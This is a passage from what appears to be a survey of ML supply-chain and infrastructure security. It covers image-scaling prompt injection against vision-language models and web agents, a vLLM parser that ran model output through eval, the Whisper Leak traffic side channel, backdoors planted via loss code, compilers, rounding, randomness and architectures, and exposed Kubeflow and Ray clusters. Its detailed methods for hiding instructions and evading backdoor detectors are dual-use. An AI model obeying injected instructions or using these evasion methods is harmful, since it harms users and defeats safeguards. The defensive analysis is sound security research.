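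Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) exploited that remaining gap in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to make scenes full of fine texture, such as woven fabric or dense foliage, whose light and dark areas form words once the detail disappears. Averaging every pixel would probably not remove these words, because they lie in the broad pattern of the image. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but did in a smaller copy. Across four commercial models and 300 images, this happened in 58.75% of cases at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 5.60% at 336 by 336.

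Few services would shrink an image to 64 pixels, so this method poses a modest threat for now. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, AI agents browsing those pages acted on the hidden instructions only about 4% of the time. The test measured what models reported, so a person might have spotted some of the words at full size. However, Zhao and colleagues finalized their images before showing them to the four models. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusted each image in response to the target's answers and succeeded in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 32.1% for images that stayed the same.

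One defence is to read the image at several sizes and reject it if the readings differ. In a separate test, such a detector cut the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of the harmless images used for comparison. Against attackers who had adapted to it once, it cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. Some attacks still succeed, whereas area scaling prevents the older attack. Asking the user before an assistant sends private data would limit the damage from both attacks.

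### Mistaking text for commands

Code also processes typed text before it reaches the model. vLLM marks an image's place in a prompt with special character sequences. Before version 0.20.0, it treated ordinary text containing the same sequences as real markers. The server then looked for image data that did not exist and could crash, according to NixOS. An attacker may also alter the chat template, which formats a conversation as input for the model, though that file usually comes with the model.

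The same confusion is more dangerous in the model's output. A language model produces only text, so a developer who wants it to search a database or send an email has to connect it to tools. The model writes a tool call, a short request that names a function and the values to pass to it, and a parser in the server converts this text into data that a program can use. For instance, the parser has to interpret "12" as either a number or two characters.

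vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, made this decision unsafely. When it did not recognise the type of a value, it handed the text to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. For a number or a list, eval returns the right value, so the parser would have worked in ordinary tests. But if the text contained a program, the server ran it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) entry, any logged-in user who could get the model to put code into a tool call could run that code on the server. Models often repeat text on request, so this was not a demanding condition. The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, has a score of 8.8. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* entry dates the parser to July 2025 and the disclosure to August 20, when the developers also released a patch.

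Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* entry rates the flaw as important but not critical because an attacker needs a valid login. That reasoning applies when a company controls access to its servers, but anyone who could send a request to a vLLM server using this parser with default settings could have tried the attack.

The usual repair is to use a parser, such as the one included with Python, that builds only plain values like numbers, text and lists and rejects everything else. The same caution applies wherever a program puts a model's reply into a database command, a file path or a web page. Anyone who writes part of the model's input can influence its output, even if they are not the user. In the Gemini CLI attack, the user was honest and the instructions came from an image. Because testing the model cannot rule out a harmful tool call, the code that receives the model's text has to check it.

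This case supports NVIDIA's argument that such flaws belong to the software around a model. Qwen3-Coder's weights needed no repair, and the CVE was assigned to vLLM, whose developers could fix the cause.

### Watching the reply arrive

Chat services usually send a reply in pieces as the model produces it, often one token at a time, so that the user can start reading immediately. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its size, because the encrypted data are as long as the original plus a constant. A longer token therefore makes a larger packet. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that an eavesdropper could infer the length of each token from the packet sizes and often reconstruct the reply.

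In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether packet sizes and timing also reveal what a conversation is about. They assumed an eavesdropper who can watch encrypted traffic but not decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. They chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version to a model 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and repeated the experiment with 28 commercial models. They added random extra spaces to make every question unique, so that stored answers would not distort the timing.

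They then trained three types of classifier to recognise the topic from the traffic, keeping back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. They scored each classifier on a combination of precision (the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). A score of 100% means the classifier flagged every conversation on the topic and no others. For 13 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored 98% or more. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough to recognise the topic.

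Real surveillance is harder because few conversations concern any given topic. McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching at least 20% of the target conversations. Eight of those models kept that precision when the share caught rose to 50%. In its announcement of *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft concluded that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify users" who ask a popular chatbot about such topics.

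The data do not justify that much confidence. Suppose a classifier catches half of the target conversations and wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 4,000. Given one target conversation among 10,000 unrelated ones, it would raise an average of 2.5 false alarms and 0.5 correct ones, so only one flag in six would be right. With at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model, the experiment could not reliably rule out such an error rate. Microsoft acknowledges that the figures are projections from limited data. However, a determined eavesdropper might do better than the researchers, because the attack improved with more training data in an extended test on GPT-4o, and watching the same person over many conversations would provide further evidence.

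McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect.

| Countermeasure | Service | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text of varying length | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time (simulated) | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets at random moments | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

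OpenAI now adds a field of random text, varying in length, to each piece of a reply. Microsoft's Azure service copied this, Mistral introduced something similar, and xAI also deployed a protection. Microsoft says that the remaining risk on Azure is no longer practical. That is surprising given a score of 92.9%, but the main experiment offers some support. GPT-4o mini on Azure had a score of 93.4% in that experiment, and its projected precision was 100% when catching 5% of target conversations but only 2.3% when catching 10%. An eavesdropper at that level would either miss nearly all target conversations or get mostly false alarms. These results cover only the attack methods that the researchers tried.

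In the simulations, sending several tokens together protected GPT-4o mini much less than most other models. The method is also unreliable, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about four tokens at a time and were still among the 17 most exposed. Dummy packets don't slow the reply but can triple the network traffic, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*. The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025, but some declined to act or never answered.

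This leak comes from sending a reply while the model is still generating it, so unlike the parser flaw, it has no faulty line of code to correct. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide far more, but it would add traffic and slow replies. Users can avoid most of the leak by choosing a service that delivers the whole answer at once, because an eavesdropper then learns little more than its total length and the time it took.

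## 2020 onward: libraries and compilers that plant backdoors in models

In the attacks on images, tool calls and streamed replies, the model worked as its makers intended. But the software that trains a model or prepares it for use can change what the model does. A company may check its data, choose sensible settings and train on its own machines, and still end up with a backdoored model because of a few lines in a library.

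Earlier backdoor attacks required control over the training data or the training run. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the code that computes the loss, the number that measures a model's error during training. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

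### Poisoning the loss

The framework adjusts the weights using the gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each weight, so whoever controls the loss controls what the model learns. An attack is also easy to hide in loss code. Transformers, a widely used library of language models, had separate loss code for each of its many models, and its tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added their attack to a copy of Transformers, and the altered code passed all of the library's unit tests.

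When the training program hands over a batch of examples, the malicious code first computes the ordinary loss, l_main. It then copies some of the examples, adds the trigger and attaches the attacker's label. For instance, it might put a pattern of nine pixels on every photograph and label them all "hen". The model's error on these copies is l_backdoor. The code can also compute l_evasion, a penalty for showing the signs that backdoor detectors look for. It returns a weighted sum of the three to the training program:

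l = a0·l_main + a1·l_backdoor + a2·l_evasion

The rest of the program trains the model as usual, except that it reduces all three errors. The poisoned examples exist only briefly in memory, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal them.

The attacker's difficulty is choosing a0, a1 and a2. The tasks conflict, since the main task requires the model to label a dog with nine odd pixels as a dog, while the backdoor requires it to label the same image as a hen. If a1 is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy falls and someone may investigate. The right balance depends on the data and the model, and can shift during training. An attacker who ran the training could try several values, but a blind attacker has to release the code without seeing the result.

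Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code set the coefficients during training with an existing technique, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm. It computes a separate gradient g for each loss, then finds the coefficients a that make the combined gradient as short as possible. That is, it minimises ‖a0·g0 + a1·g1 + a2·g2‖², where the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1.

An example with two losses and two weights shows why this works. Let the main gradient be (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient be (0, 2). If the main loss has coefficient a and the backdoor loss has coefficient 1 − a, the combined gradient is (a, 2(1 − a)). Its squared length, a² + 4(1 − a)², is smallest when the derivative, 2a − 8(1 − a), is zero, which happens at a = 0.8. The coefficients are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4).

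A small step against this gradient reduces each loss at a rate equal to the dot product of that loss's own gradient and this one. The rate is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the main loss and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the backdoor loss, so both fall equally fast. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the combined gradient would be (0.5, 1) and the rates would be 0.5 and 2, so the backdoor loss would fall four times as fast as the main loss.

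In practice, the advantage can be modest. In a test with one main task and two backdoors, equal fixed coefficients gave 94.5% accuracy on the main task, compared with 96.0% for the automatic method, and both backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time. The automatic method mainly protects the attacker against a bad initial choice of coefficients, which nobody can correct later.

### What the loss attack achieved

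Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on several kinds of model. The table shows accuracy on the normal task without and with the backdoor, and how often the backdoored model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Normal task | Trigger and hidden behaviour | Normal accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (trained from scratch) | Nine-pixel pattern: answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 99% |
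| Recognising objects (further training) | One pixel: answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 99% |
| Recognising objects (further training) | A toy in the scene: answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns: add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel: identify four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood": answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 98% |

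The face counter is the most worrying case. A building's operator might publish attendance figures because they seem harmless, but with the trigger present, the output would encode who was in the picture. The model identified people correctly only 62% of the time, but it was not designed to recognise individuals. Any review that mentions the director Ed Wood sets off the film review backdoor, so an attacker does not need to tamper with the input.

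The attack slows training. Each poisoned batch requires one extra run through the model, two extra gradient computations and more memory. To limit this overhead, the code can wait until training is nearly finished, or it can attack one batch in ten and replace half the examples in that batch. With this lighter version, the film review model's accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without an attack. A user would notice the delay only if they knew how long training should take on that hardware with those settings, and few frameworks come with such figures.

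Existing backdoor detectors did not help much either, because the attacker could train the model to pass them. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a model give the same answer for every image, and flags the model if that patch is very small. The evasion loss made the model resist the patches that Neural Cleanse finds, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Another defence limits how much unusual examples can influence training. It works against a dataset with a few poisoned files, but the loss attack can put the backdoor into every batch, where it is no longer unusual. The backdoor remained at least 99% accurate in both tests.

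Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a different defence, based on the computational graph that a framework keeps to record the operations leading from the input to the loss. Computing a second loss requires another run through the model, which adds a branch to the graph. An expert could check and sign the correct graph, and the training program could compare its own graph with the signed one. It would have to do this at every step because the attack can succeed even if it runs only occasionally.

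This comparison should catch the attack as described, which assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. But a malicious package usually runs with the same permissions as the rest of the training program, so it might disable the comparison. The comparison would be safer in a separate program that the package cannot reach.

### A malicious compiler

A compiler can plant a backdoor in a model even when the training code is clean. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a popular open-source compiler for machine learning models, so that it added a trigger detector and a switch while translating a trained model into machine code. If the detector finds the trigger, the switch replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The backdoor worked every time in their tests and did not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. Because the weights stay the same, inspecting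 the model before compilation won't reveal the backdoor, and retraining won't help if the same compiler processes the new version.

A compiler can add any logic to a model, so the trigger can be far more elaborate than a coloured square. The text trigger is a pattern in the spacing between repeated words, such as "and". Seven occurrences with up to nine possible gaps each give 9⁷ patterns, or about 4.8 million. Clifford and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for their chosen pattern and found no match. In their demonstration, a filter for harmful content approved a passage about blowing up buses and train stations because its "and"s fell at the right intervals. The image trigger slightly shifts the colours in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value is either shifted or not, which gives 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many for random testing to find the right one.

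The attacker still has to get the compiler, or its output, to the victim. A user might download a model that someone else has compiled, install a compiler without access to its source code, or use a compiler to which an attacker has contributed support for a new chip. Reviewing the source code helps only in the last case, and even then automated tools would probably miss the backdoor because it contains no memory error or other recognisable mistake.

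Inspecting the compiled model is not much easier. Clifford and colleagues used a reverse-engineering tool to turn an infected language model back into readable code. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. The backdoor's function names gave some hint of what it did, but an attacker distributing a compiled model could remove them.

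Other checks are only partly effective. A digital signature on a model proves who published it, but the publisher may have used an infected compiler without knowing. A user could run the model twice, adding faint random noise to the input the second time. The noise would probably destroy the trigger, and two very different answers would reveal the backdoor. But this doubles the computation needed for every answer, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

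Clifford and colleagues conclude that users need provenance, meaning reliable evidence of where each component came from and how it was made. One step towards this is a reproducible build, a compilation process that lets independent people produce identical files from the same source code. If a published compiler differs from the one they built, someone has probably tampered with it. This check would expose a tampered-with download, but not a backdoor in the public source code, because everyone would build it into their own copies. The tools used for the check also need to come from different places, because a compiler could insert a backdoor into new copies of itself even when their source code is clean, as Ken Thompson described in 1984.

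### When the compiler is honest

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, achieved a similar result with unmodified official compilers. The attacker instead exploits rounding to prepare a model that behaves normally until the victim compiles it.

Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of operations can affect the last digits of a result. Compilers change this order to save time. In Chen and colleagues' example, a small model computes

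((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

and the compiler simplifies it to 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically identical. But imagine a machine that keeps only three significant digits, and let x be 97.6. In the original formula, 9.76 + 0.3 is 10.06, which the machine rounds to 10.1. Subtracting 0.1 gives 10.0. The compiled formula gives 9.76 + 0.2 = 9.96. Real machines keep many more digits, so the differences are much smaller. Chen and colleagues compared three models before and after compilation and found that the outputs differed by less than a millionth. On 100 randomly chosen test inputs per model, this never changed the answer.

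An attacker can magnify such a difference with an activation function, a step in a neural network that typically lets a value through if it is above some threshold and otherwise blocks it. The attacker first finds a trigger that produces unusually large values just before the first activation. Rounding makes these values differ slightly between the original model and the compiled one. The attacker sets the threshold between them, so that the signal passes only if the trigger is present and the model has been compiled. The attacker then trains the later layers to produce a chosen answer when they receive this signal.

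Chen and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers with three compilers: PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. They report that the trigger worked 100% of the time after compilation, although their detailed results range from 96.6% to 100% across the combinations of model, compiler and processor. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing their outputs on a normal test set would show almost no difference.

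The attacker can make the backdoor work in only one configuration. A model prepared for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU responded to the trigger 99.8% of the time in that setup, but only at chance level with the same compiler on a CPU or with the other two compilers. A security team that tested the model on slightly different hardware would miss the backdoor.

There is no simple fix. Further training on clean data cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 24% and 18% on two models that sort images into ten classes, compared with about 10% for a clean model. Formal verification can prove that a compiler's transformations are logically correct, but that doesn't rule out this attack, whose transformations are correct apart from rounding. It makes sense to test the compiled model for backdoors, since that is the version people will use, but compilation often removes the ability to compute gradients,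 which detectors such as Neural Cleanse need. A compiler could keep the original order of operations, but it would lose some of the speed that people use it for.

NVIDIA's rule against CVEs for models makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights, and this case also fits that exception. The compiler works as designed, and fixing it would reduce speed for every user, so it is better to record the flaw against the model file.

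### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues also looked for what they call natural triggers in the 100 most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a public hub for models. They found such triggers in 31 of the models, including some from well-known companies, but this does not mean that those models contain backdoors.

To find a natural trigger, the researchers started with an ordinary photograph and adjusted it until the model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied. A tiny rounding difference can then change which answer scores highest, so they checked whether compilation changed the answer. If it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values, a few at a time, for as long as the answer still changed in at least 80% of trials. They called the remaining pixels the trigger. In one case, they could randomise 25,373 pixels. If the image measured 224 by 224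 pixels, a common size for such models, the "trigger" was about half of it.

The experiment shows that compilation can change the answers of widely used models, and that someone can search for inputs where this happens reliably. A company that tests only the uncompiled model could therefore approve an input that later gets a different answer. But a normal backdoor trigger is a small feature that an attacker can add to almost any image to get a chosen answer. The natural triggers take up much of the image and only switch the model between two answers that it already rated almost equally likely. Anyone able to alter an image that much could probably fool the uncompiled model too. The results also don't suggest that anyone tampered with the models. The planted backdoors are much stronger evidence of a security problem than the natural triggers.

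### Tampering with randomness

Training also depends on random numbers, for example to set a network's starting weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can backdoor some simple networks by tampering with these numbers alone. They give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company follows the agreed training method and uses the bank's data, but supplies its own random numbers. Later, for a fee, it can secretly tell applicants how to guarantee approval by slightly changing their details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

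In one of these networks, a single hidden layer contains many "random features". Each feature multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds the results and takes the cosine of the sum. Training does not change these weights, only how much each feature counts towards the answer. The dishonest company picks weights that look random but have a hidden relationship to a secret list of numbers. Adding this list to any input shifts the sum inside every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every feature changes sign, and so does the weighted total that determines approval or rejection.

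The bank cannot detect this even if it sees all the weights, training data and random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient test for the backdoor would also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems.

This is a stronger guarantee than any experiment could give, but it covers a narrow case. Training continues to change all the layers of most modern networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the backdoor survives this. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the secret by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a different backdoor that works with any classifier and can survive further training. It adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. People who can only query the model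 cannot find this check, but someone who examines the network's structure might.

To prevent tampering, the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the training method. Producing such a proof currently takes far more computation than the training. The bank could also add random noise to every application before the model sees it, but this defense works only if the noise is larger than the changes the attacker makes.

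*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a much cruder version of the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. With common settings, the starting noise and the user's prompt completely determine the image. A malicious package can replace the function that supplies the noise with one that always returns the same values. An attacker who guesses the prompt can then predict the image. In tests on three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, the results matched exactly.

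The effect is weak if the attacker does not know the prompt. On a scale where identical images score 1, images made with the attacker's noise scored 0.22 at the usual settings, compared with 0.11 for independent noise. You and colleagues call the attack inherently undetectable because it does not change the model's weights, but in their demonstration three runs of one prompt produced the same picture of a cat, which most users would find odd. The package could avoid such repetition by interfering only with selected prompts.

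As a defence, they feed the model random numbers from a quantum device. They concede that the cheaper hardware sources in ordinary computers would also stop an attacker from fixing the noise. But a package that can replace one function can probably also replace the code that delivers the new numbers. Removing the package is more reliable and ends this attack completely, but after a loss-code attack the backdoor remains in the weights even when the malicious library is gone.

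### Backdoors in the architecture

A model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and operations, is also code that people download and reuse. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in the architecture and found that it could survive retraining from scratch, because retraining replaces the weights but leaves the extra operations in place. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a later experiment by Langford and colleagues in which such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after retraining, while a conventional backdoor, stored in the weights, worked less than 2% of the time.

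These early architectural backdoors changed the model's answer to the attacker's own input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reaches other users' data. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch to keep its GPUs busy. Each user's calculations should stay separate, but all the data pass through the same model at the same time, so a few added operations can copy values from one user's place in the batch to another's.

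The attacker sends a request that begins with a secret word and waits for the system to process it in the same batch as another user's request. The backdoor can then copy the victim's reply to the attacker or replace it with text the attacker chose. Both methods work every time once the trigger is active. A less reliable method pushes the model's internal values in a chosen direction, which can bias the victim's reply or make the model repeat the victim's question. If the model repeats the question and the backdoor also copies the reply, the attacker can learn what the victim asked.

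Küchler and colleagues also built a defence that works even if nobody spots the malicious code. Their program labels each user's data, follows the labels through every operation in the model and checks whether one user's data can affect another's result. If the model passes, this proves that it keeps users separate, whatever the trigger. The proof assumes that the server handles batches correctly and that the compiler translates the model faithfully, so a compiler like ImpNet's could still add a leak afterwards.

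The check flagged more than 200 models from Hugging Face that mix users' data by accident. The cause was dynamic quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers less precisely and chooses the rounding scale while the model runs. If the server uses one scale for the whole batch, a very large value in one request changes the rounding in all the others. This leak is much weaker than a backdoor that copies entire replies, but it breaks the same rule. Calculating a separate scale for each user would remove the leak.

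### Would code review catch these changes?

Most of these attacks require someone to add suspicious code to a library, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that inspection can find attacks like theirs. Code that alters training images and runs the model a second time has no good purpose in a loss function, nor does code that copies data between users in a language model. Popular projects also have many contributors who might question such a change.

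The available research gives less cause for confidence. Childress and colleagues report that in a study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a backdoor in a model's architecture. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, describe a backdoor for models that handle both images and text, which they designed to look harmless in a routine inspection. It adds a fixed list of numbers s to the model's internal values h:

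h′ = h + s·T(x)

The function T(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so the model is unchanged on normal inputs. To find s, the attacker averages the model's internal values over prompts that show the desired behaviour and subtracts the average over ordinary prompts. In one model, the code sat in a component called a "sparse residual", which sounds like a normal part of a network.

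The change is small and sits among the model's ordinary operations. Briglia and colleagues argue that such changes are even harder to find in models with several connected parts than in the simpler models that earlier studies examined.

Reviewers can also check only code they can read, which excludes a compiler distributed without its source and training on another company's machines. Chen and colleagues' attack contains no malicious code to find, because the harm comes from prepared weights and ordinary rounding. AI tools like those now searching PyTorch for bugs could make it much easier to examine every change, but they would face the same limits.

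Review is most useful when a narrower check backs it up. A signed computational graph reveals an added loss, a reproducible build reveals an altered compiler, and Küchler and colleagues' program rules out mixing between users. Each tests one specific property, so it works even if the reviewer suspects nothing. Comparing outputs is weaker because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. It did work well on the accidental converter bug that lowered MobileNet's accuracy, because that bug affected many ordinary images.

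### No confirmed case in a real library

There appears to be no public record of a library or compiler planting a backdoor in a model outside a research experiment. Attackers have inserted malicious code into real AI packages since 2022, but for other purposes, such as stealing credentials.

Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds, affecting 51,700 models. Some files, including the publicly available model SoccerTwos.onnx, contained structures resembling architectural backdoors, though an unusual branch in a model may have an innocent explanation. No public analysis had shown that anyone could activate these structures, so Childress and colleagues treat them as suspicious rather than confirmed.

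The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since these backdoors leave normal accuracy almost unchanged and few organisations look for them. But attackers have good reason to prefer simpler methods. Someone who can run code on a company's training machine can steal passwords, data and finished models immediately. A model backdoor is useful only if the company deploys the model and the attacker, or an unwitting user, can later get the trigger into its input. It would mainly suit an attacker who can wait and who wants to influence a particular system for a long time, such as a content filter or a loan model.

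## 2020 onward: machine learning services left open to the internet

Many machine learning tools, including job schedulers such as Ray, exist to run whatever code their users send. Notebooks let researchers type code into a web page for a server to run, and pipeline managers run a series of programs in order. If such a tool has no login and is reachable over the internet, strangers can control the machines behind it. Attackers can therefore often steal passwords or computing power without hiding malicious code in a library. This exposure is usually a misconfiguration rather than a coding error.

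### Cryptocurrency mining on Kubeflow

In April 2020, Microsoft noticed the same suspicious container on many of the Kubernetes clusters it monitors. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. The container held XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency, so the attacker earned coins from calculations run on machines the victim paid for. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) put the number of affected clusters in the tens. Most ran Kubeflow, a toolkit that began as a way to run TensorFlow jobs on Kubernetes. The miners were often in a workspace named "anonymous", Kubeflow's default name for a new one, so Microsoft concluded that the attackers had come in through Kubeflow.

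By default, people outside the cluster could open Kubeflow's dashboard, the web page that controls it, only by tunnelling through Kubernetes' control server. Some users, probably for convenience, changed a network setting so that they could open the dashboard directly in a browser, which exposed it to everyone else too. An intruder could then start a new notebook from a container of their choice, or run code in an ordinary notebook, whose built-in credentials allowed it to start more containers.

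A second campaign followed a year later. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) describes new containers that appeared on many clusters simultaneously in late May 2021, which suggests that the attackers had scanned for targets beforehand. This time they used Kubeflow's pipeline manager. The containers came from TensorFlow's official account, but the attackers had configured them to run mining programs. Each cluster received at least one container for mining on CPUs and another for mining on GPUs.

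After the first campaign, Microsoft advised operators to allow only trusted containers. That would not have stopped the second campaign, because operators of a machine learning cluster have good reason to trust TensorFlow containers. Kubeflow supported logins, and requiring one on the exposed dashboards would have blocked both campaigns as Microsoft described them.

### Ray's missing login

Ray handles models too large for one machine's memory by dividing a Python program into tasks and distributing them over a cluster. Its developer, Anyscale, says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use Ray. Ray's dashboard includes a job interface, which accepts a command over the network and runs it on the cluster. Until late 2025, the open-source version of Ray had no way to check who was sending the command.

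The security company Bishop Fox reported this and two other flaws to Anyscale in August 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. By the end of November, Bishop Fox and other researchers had made five CVEs public. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, concerned the missing login and had a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale denied that it was a vulnerability, so the entry is labelled "disputed", meaning that the CVE Program takes no position on who is right.

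Anyscale explained in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that running code for remote users is Ray's "core value proposition", so the security boundary has to lie outside the cluster, in the surrounding network. One of the four other flaws let an attacker run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address. Anyscale fixed it, but pointed out that the flaw gave attackers no extra power, because anyone who could reach the dashboard could already ask Ray to run the same code. The company had decided against adding a login, fearing that users would rely on it and neglect network security. However, it accepted that a login could be useful as a second layer of protection and promised to add one.

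Anyscale's argument is sound as long as strangers cannot reach the cluster. But attackers had probably been using exposed clusters for almost three months by the time the company published it.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024, Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running applications, reported that attackers were exploiting the missing login, a vulnerability it named ShadowRay. The earliest trace it found was a command from September 5, 2023, which made a Ray cluster open a remote-control connection to the attackers. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

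Estimates of the scale differ. Oligo's report gave figures of thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Two days later, *March 28, 2024* (2024), an advisory from the internet-scanning company Censys, counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide. The figures may be compatible, because a cluster can contain many machines while exposing only one to the internet. Some owners may also have closed their clusters to the internet after reading Oligo's report.

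Most of the clusters that Oligo identified already contained mining programs or remote-control connections. Oligo estimated that the machines attackers might have compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, which appears to be the value of the equipment rather than the attackers' profit. A single GPU machine could cost up to $858,480 a year to rent from Amazon, so renting about 1,165 of the most expensive machines for a year would cost a billion dollars.

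The secrets on these machines may have been worth more than the mining. Training jobs often hold credentials, and on the compromised clusters Oligo found production database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and Hugging Face. An attacker with a Hugging Face token could replace a company's published models and so reach everyone who downloaded them. Ray's job history showed that attackers had read files of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords. For most of the other secrets, Oligo showed only that attackers could have taken them.

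The first attacks on Kubeflow came more than three years before the attacks on Ray and worked in much the same way. Oligo nevertheless called the Ray attacks the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in modern AI infrastructure, and MITRE's entry repeats the claim. The claim holds only if an open dashboard without a CVE is not a vulnerability, which is hard to reconcile with Oligo's view of Ray.

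Many security scanners ignore CVEs labelled "disputed", and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list this one at the time. A company could therefore scan its systems, receive no warning and leave a cluster open. Even a company that knew about the problem had no corrected version to install and had to restrict access to its network. Anyscale responded within days with *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), which described the affected clusters as misconfigured, and released a tool that helped users check whether theirs were exposed.

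### ShadowRay 2.0

The problem persisted despite the tool. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, a report for Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) wrote that a new group using the name IronErn440 was exploiting the same missing login. They found the campaign in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, a count that apparently came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They confirmed that only "a portion" of these were vulnerable or compromised, without giving a figure, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Exposure probably grew a great deal, but it is unclear by how much. Their text compares the 230,000 with "a few thousand" in the first campaign, while a chart caption describes a tenfold increase, which would imply about 20,000 at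 the start.

The attackers looked for targets by sending a small test job to many addresses. Any server that ran the job contacted an address the attackers were watching, which showed them that the server was vulnerable. They then submitted longer programs. When a program failed, Ray's dashboard displayed the error message to them as it would to any user, and they corrected the program and tried again. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of this code, because it contained needless explanatory comments, including one that read like a reply to a request.

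The attackers then used Ray's scheduler to spread through the cluster. Ray normally chooses which machine runs a task, but a developer can specify the machine. The attackers' program retrieved a list of all working machines from Ray and assigned one copy of the malware to each. This required no further flaw or stolen password, and Ray handled it like any other distributed job. The compromised clusters also searched the internet for other open Ray dashboards, so the infection could spread from one organisation to another.

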